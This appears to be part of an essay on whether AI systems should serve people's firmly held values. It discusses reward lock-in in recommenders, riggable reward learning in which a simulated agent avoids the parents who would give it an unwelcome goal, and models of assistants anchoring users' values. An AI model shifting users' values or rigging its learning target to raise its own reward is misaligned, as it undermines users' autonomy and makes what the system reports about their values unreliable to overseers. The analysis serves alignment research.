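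A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. He scores the first exposure at −100 but each later one at +100, so converting him gives a higher total from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

To prevent this, a designer might score everything by the values Bob has at the start. If he starts in his natural state, the system never shows him conspiracy content, which is the protection a defender of resistant values hopes for. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows it to him at every step. If he loses interest, the system draws him back in over his objections, because it still scores its actions by his old values. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because while he is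 locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

Bob's conspiracy theories could easily be mistaken for a resistant core. A researcher who argued with him while the system was running might fail for years to change his mind. But in this example he would recover as soon as the system stopped influencing him. The system does for Bob what the grandmother did for Ida by speaking after each opposing message.

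Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence look desirable, which is a reason to doubt that the system should always serve the natural state. For example, a man might hate exercise, come to love it once he is fit, and lose both his fitness and his enthusiasm when he stops. Many people would want the system to get him exercising. We prefer one of Bob's states because of what we think about conspiracy theories, and the model doesn't contain that judgement.

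### Four ways to serve a fixed point

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Four of them are plausible ways to serve a resistant value.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | With Ida settled at 8 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | hers when the system starts | serves 8 | can lock her in, or even change her |
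| Natural-shift reward | those she would have had without the system | serves 8 for as long as she would have stayed there | accepts whatever other influences produce |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer picks | serves the designer's choice | the designer has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | all those she could come to have | acts only where 8, 2 and the rest agree | often does nothing |

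Serving someone's initial values doesn't guarantee that she keeps them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Becoming a poet destroys the ambition, because he hates being one and scores every further step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him anyway, because the young Derek would have wanted it to.

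The natural-shift objective is supposed to prevent lock-in by letting the standard move as the person would have moved without the system. This would help someone who was already changing, but it makes no difference at a fixed point. If Ida would have stayed at 8 for the rest of her life, her natural evolution is 8 at every step, and the system would do the same thing under both objectives. The natural-shift objective therefore doesn't prevent lock-in for the people whose values are most resistant.

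It is also hard to know what would have happened without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating how people's preferences would change if a recommender chose items at random. They treat these changes as safe and penalise a recommender if people like its choices much more than they would have with the safe preferences. In simulations with artificial users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse on their evaluation than a short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The researchers accept that the method will also penalise harmless changes.

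A random recommender is a reasonable stand-in for having no recommender, but it isn't neutral. If four fifths of the videos on a site praise family loyalty, about four fifths of a random feed will too. A stand-in for having no chat assistant is harder to identify, because without an assistant Ida might have asked a friend, read a book or not asked at all. Once her friends have assistants too, switching hers off no longer shows what she would have been like without AI.

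A privileged reward function requires no estimate of a baseline, because the designer decides which values are right. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category. The designer could also pick Ida's 8, but her resistance would not justify that choice, since Nora is just as resistant at 2. As in Derek's case, pursuing the chosen values may also lead the person away from them.

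Unambiguous desirability requires less agreement about values. A policy passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could reach. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. Switching Ida to a cheaper electricity supplier would probably pass, because she would welcome it at 2 as well as at 8. Helping her get her nephew a job ahead of a better-qualified stranger would fail, because she would object at 2.

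Kanwal and Tran criticise this test because inaction always passes, and in realistic cases the system would often end up doing nothing. The problem is worse for a more persuasive system, because the more states it could bring Ida to, the more possible versions of her can veto what it does. A highly persuasive assistant would have to refuse the request about her nephew because a version of Ida she will probably never become would object.

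### What resistance does offer

So far we have assumed that the system knows what people value. In practice it has to learn this, and it may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this danger with the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Rewards are easier to get in banking, so that goal would earn her 10, and medicine only 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask.

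Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's own actions can change the result it should expect. They call it uninfluenceable if those actions affect only how much the learner finds out about a fact that is already settled:

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum runs over all the environments the learner might be in. The learner's history of actions and observations matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

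Some processes fall in between. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child is then equally likely to hear either answer whichever parent she asks, so she can't rig the expected result. But when the parents disagree, her choice of parent still decides the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues simulated a simple agent on a grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them. Until it asked, it counted itself as half a banker, so it took the money and scored itself 4.9. By the standard it would have learned from either parent, it earned −0.1. In another version, the mother's answer was the correct one but the father stood nearer. To save time, the agent asked the father, and it earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that followed the mother's answer.

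Resistant values would prevent some of this. If nothing the system did could change whether Ida puts family first, it would gain nothing by trying to persuade her and could only find out whether she does. The origin of her value doesn't matter, because a value her grandmother taught her is as hard to rig as one she was born with if both are equally hard to change. This is the best reason for a designer to care about resistance, and it holds even if nobody has uninfluenced values.

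However, this protection works only if Ida can't be moved at all, and experiments show only that people move a little. Someone who moved 1% of the remaining distance toward the system's position in each conversation would look immovable in most studies, but after 100 conversations she would be 63% of the way there if nothing pulled her back. The fifteen-minute conversations with AI systems described earlier changed people's policy attitudes much faster than that, though most of the effect faded.

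Resistance also makes influence less rewarding at first, which may deter a system that plans only for the near future. Suppose a user's daily satisfaction is 6 out of 10 and would be 7 if she held different values. Changing her values takes 60 days of irritating persuasion, during which her satisfaction is only 4. The system loses 120 points over those 60 days and then gains 1 a day, so persuasion raises the total only after day 180. A system that plans a month ahead would therefore leave her alone, while one that plans a year ahead would persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which the change in values is possible and irreversible. If the change raises average satisfaction, a system that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will bring it about.

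Short-sighted systems also have faults. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but makes users trust the site less later. Only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss of trust into account.

A system can also rig what it learns about Ida without changing her. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's stated preferences depend on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. People also view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A system that found family loyalty convenient could ask Ida about her own sick mother instead of a stranger's, and its record of her values would be wrong however firmly she held them.

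Armstrong and colleagues suggest a different way to stop a system from influencing its own target. If we tell the system to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what the envelope contains. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that goal itself. If we tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope "if we had not turned you on", it again can't affect the goal, even if the person who writes it is extremely gullible. A designer can therefore make the target unriggable without relying on people to resist persuasion, as long as there is a clear answer to what they would have written.

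### Growing up with the system

If an adult formed her values before she used an AI system, we can at least ask what she valued then. A child who has talked to an assistant since she learned to speak has no such earlier self. We can still ask what she would have valued without it, much as we can ask what language the Swedish adoptees would have spoken in China. But we could answer the question about the adoptees by finding out what their neighbours there speak, and we have no similar comparison for the child.

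Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that conditions early in life shape people's core values. They also cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence. If that is right, resistance protects people least while their core values are still forming.

In the twins' case, a single early message from an assistant could determine where Nora ends up. She started at 5, heard her teacher first and settled near 2. If an assistant had said 7 to her first, she would have moved to 6. She would then have been too far from her teacher's 2 to be affected by it, but close enough to her grandmother's 8 to move toward it. At thirty she would be between 7 and 8 and would ignore every argument for 2. A designer who then tested whether the assistant could move her to 2 would find that it couldn't, and might certify her values as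 safe from its influence.

The assistant could also change how she judges everyone else. Children prefer kind informants who have been right before, so she would readily trust an assistant that is always patient and consistently gets her homework right. She might then check what her parents say against what it has told her, in which case the assistant would have helped shape the judgment that is supposed to protect her from its influence.

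There can't yet be direct evidence on how growing up with an AI assistant affects adult values. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so everyone who has lived with it since birth is under four. The case for worrying rests on what we know about the influence of parents, schools and languages, and an assistant may matter much less than they do. But by the time we could measure its effect on a generation of adults, their values would already be hard to change.

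### An assistant that remembers who you were

An assistant could also shape adults who had firm values before they met it. Tomašev and colleagues model a user whose assistant keeps a record of her values and behaves in line with it. Leaving out her friends and random changes of mind, there are two equations:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

V is the user's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the set of values that would best suit her present circumstances. The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls her values toward its record. Tomašev and colleagues call this alignment strength because they assume that people will trust an assistant that reflects their values closely, and so will be more open to its influence. The number w measures how readily her values adapt to her circumstances, and λ measures how quickly the assistant's record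 adjusts to match her values.

Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v. In the long run, the user and the record both move at that speed, each some distance behind. To keep up, the record needs λ(V − M) to equal v, so it trails the user by v/λ. It therefore pulls her back by αv/λ at each step. To move forward at speed v despite this, she needs a pull from her circumstances of v + αv/λ. That pull is w times her distance from E, which gives

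lag = v(1 + α/λ) / w

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result and write it as (α + λ)v / (λw). If v is 0.01 and both w and λ are 0.1, a user whose assistant has no pull (α = 0) is 0.1 behind her circumstances. If α is 0.2, she is 0.3 behind. The table gives the lag for other settings of α and λ, with v and w unchanged.

| Assistant's pull | Fast record (λ = 1) | Medium record (λ = 0.1) | Slow record (λ = 0.01) |
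|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 5.10 |

The user is unlikely to notice if the assistant is holding her back. She can compare it with herself, but not with what she would have become without it. The gap between her and the assistant is v/λ, however strongly it pulls on her. In the model, this gap determines how often she uses the assistant. At the paper's default trust settings, a gap of 0.1 means she relies on it about 95% of the time, whether or not it is holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they expect flattery to make it worse by hiding the gap.

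They also simulated sudden changes in circumstances. After a very large one, users whose assistants pulled weakly soon adapted, while users whose assistants pulled strongly were still far behind when the simulation ended. By the two equations above, a user with w and λ at 0.1 would close 90% of the gap in about 23 steps with no pull and about 77 steps with α at 0.2. She would still adapt fully in the end if circumstances then stayed the same, because the record changes as she does.

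A designer who took the argument from resistance literally would set λ to 0, because if resistant values are the true target, the system has no reason to update its record once it has found them. With α at 0.2 and w at 0.1, if a user's circumstances changed by one point, her values would move only a third of a point and stop. If her circumstances kept changing, her values would fall further behind. The assistant would also have made her values more resistant, which the designer might take as evidence that he had been right about them.

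The effect could spread if institutions respond to what people value. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls E toward the population's average values, with a strength of κ. The speed of change then falls from v to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ, w and λ are all 0.1, circumstances change at half their original speed when α is 0 and at a quarter when α is 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because users slow change in their institutions, which then give users less reason to change.

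These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has measured α for a real assistant. The model also assumes that E is the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant anchored to older values might protect people from them. For example, a German Social Democrat in 1933 would have been better off with a large lag. The simulated people also never age or die, so the model leaves out the replacement of older people by younger ones, which Kiley and Vaisey think accounts for most cultural change.

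Tomašev and colleagues propose that when the user falls far behind her circumstances, the assistant should loosen its pull and update its record faster. This works well in their simulations. But the assistant would have to know where E is, and it would loosen its pull on the Social Democrat just as the society around him turned Nazi. To avoid that, it would need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

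### Governing the change, or rejecting the target

If serving people's present values can trap them, a designer could set rules for how those values change. Kanwal and Tran call this approach constructive alignment. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this influence isn't bad in itself. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, within certain constraints on how it changes her.

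One constraint limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as when long hours at work undermine the family she is working for. Another requires that she would not reject the course of her life when she looks back at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want her beliefs to stay grounded in evidence, manipulation to be limited, and her ability to act for herself to be protected.

The case of Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, shows why the limits on manipulation matter most. She now wants only to work, so her values no longer conflict, and she will look back on her career with satisfaction. She therefore meets the coherence and endorsement constraints better than most people do. Only a rule about methods of influence would exclude what the dean did to her, and someone has to write that rule. Constructive alignment is still better than serving the fixed point, because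 it directs attention to how a system changes people. Serving the fixed point would have given Beth's new values full authority.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and reject existing human preferences as the main target. They argue that people's values have often led societies into corruption and collapse, and that training on human approval rewards flattery. They propose that a system should aim to solve the user's actual problem competently, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Within those limits, it can adapt to many values. It could help Ida put her family first and Nora put strangers first, but it wouldn't help either of them bribe an official, even if bribery were normal in their town.

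On this view, a value gets no special treatment because it is hard to change through persuasion. The proposal also rules out lying to people for their own good, which a system that optimized only for results might learn to do. Kazeev and Phan give the example of exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

But they defend the floor as what people, on reflection, want from AI, so they too rely on human values, though more considered ones. The floor also wouldn't prevent much influence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate claims persuaded people about as well as inaccurate ones, so a strictly honest assistant could still change many people's minds.

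In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that any of this will produce a fixed target. People disagree, their values change, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. He calls this last problem performative target shift. For example, if millions of people grow used to assistants that make decisions for them, they may come to think it right for machines to decide. A system that first seemed overbearing would then seem well aligned.

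Großmann considers a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who suggest aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of with one set of values. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set, but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. That is true, but the change may still help, since Ida and Nora might accept a vote even though they will never agree on 8 or 2.

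### Four conditions for using a fixed point

Under any of these positions, a system can still take into account what people firmly value. An assistant would be useless to Ida if it refused to help her care for her family until philosophers agreed on whether her upbringing was a legitimate source of her values. Four conditions seem promising for deciding when a resistant value is good enough to use: the value formed before the AI influenced it, the person endorses it knowing where it came from, people with different histories share it, and it remains open to revision.

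**Formed before the AI's influence.** This condition addresses rigging directly, because the system can't rewrite a dated record of what Ida valued before she had an assistant. Such a record works like the envelope from an hour ago. The condition is also the easiest of the four to check, at least for today's adults. But it allows any earlier influence from parents, cults and governments. A record from Ida's twenties may also misrepresent her at sixty, and people who grow up with assistants will have no such record.

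Requiring that people endorse a value while knowing its origin would rule out values that rest on a lie about where they came from. It wouldn't rule out the cruelty of Edgar, the crime boss's son, because people judge their upbringing by standards that the upbringing gave them.

An AI system that tells people where their values came from could also strengthen or weaken those values by choosing which true account to give. It could truthfully tell Ida that her grandmother taught her loyalty while nursing a sick husband, or that she would hold the opposite view if her teacher had spoken first. The first account would probably strengthen her value, and the second might weaken it. Somebody other than the system should therefore tell her, or she should hear several accounts.

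Agreement across different histories is a good test for path dependence. But few values would pass, and as with unambiguous desirability, those that did would mostly specify what a system should not do.

AI could also make agreement less informative. Tomašev and colleagues show that strong social influence can pull groups with different needs toward a common average. In their model, two people whose circumstances call for positions of +1 and −1 end up at +⅓ and −⅓ if each gives the other's position as much weight as her own circumstances. They find that assistants that all follow one developer's principles can have a similar effect, even among people who have little influence on each other. If most people consult a few similar assistants, people in Lagos and Lima may agree because those assistants influenced them both.

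The first three conditions can be applied to some familiar cases.

| Value | Formed before AI | Endorsed with its origin known | Shared across histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida's loyalty to family | yes | probably | no |
| Hatred learned at a Nazi school | yes | by some | no |
| Edgar's cruelty | yes | yes | no |
| The presumption of innocence | yes | by most who hold it | no |
| Opposition to cruelty | yes | by most who hold it | more than the others |

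Edgar's cruelty and the presumption of innocence both meet the first two conditions and fail the third, so the test keeps both or rejects both, depending on whether it includes the third. To keep the presumption of innocence and reject the cruelty, a designer has to judge the values themselves and say that fair trials are good and cruelty is bad. Information about where the values came from can support that judgement but can't replace it.

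**Open to revision.** This condition requires that Ida can change her mind and that the system updates its record when she does. Otherwise, a fixed point that was acceptable when the system recorded it could hold her to a value she has since given up, as happened to the user whose record never changed.

Unfortunately, it conflicts with the main benefit of a resistant target. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the system is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. If Ida can tell the system that she has changed, the system can also benefit from having changed her. In the table of lags, an assistant with α at 0.2 and a fast record holds her back by only 0.02, but that record would also take in almost immediately anything the assistant had talked her into.

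A designer can make this conflict less severe. Ida could revise the record once a year, with the help of a person she trusts, after a month in which the assistant had said nothing about family or strangers. Any short-lived effects would fade before she made her revisions. The process would still be riggable, because the system could plan more than a month ahead. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

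The old record could also help detect unusual changes in Ida's values, instead of serving as a target. If her values had moved much further than those of similar people who didn't use the assistant, someone could look into what it had been telling her, without assuming the change was bad. The 2022 work on recommenders similarly suggests flagging unusual shifts for investigation. But this requires a comparison group that AI has influenced much less, which will be harder to find each year.
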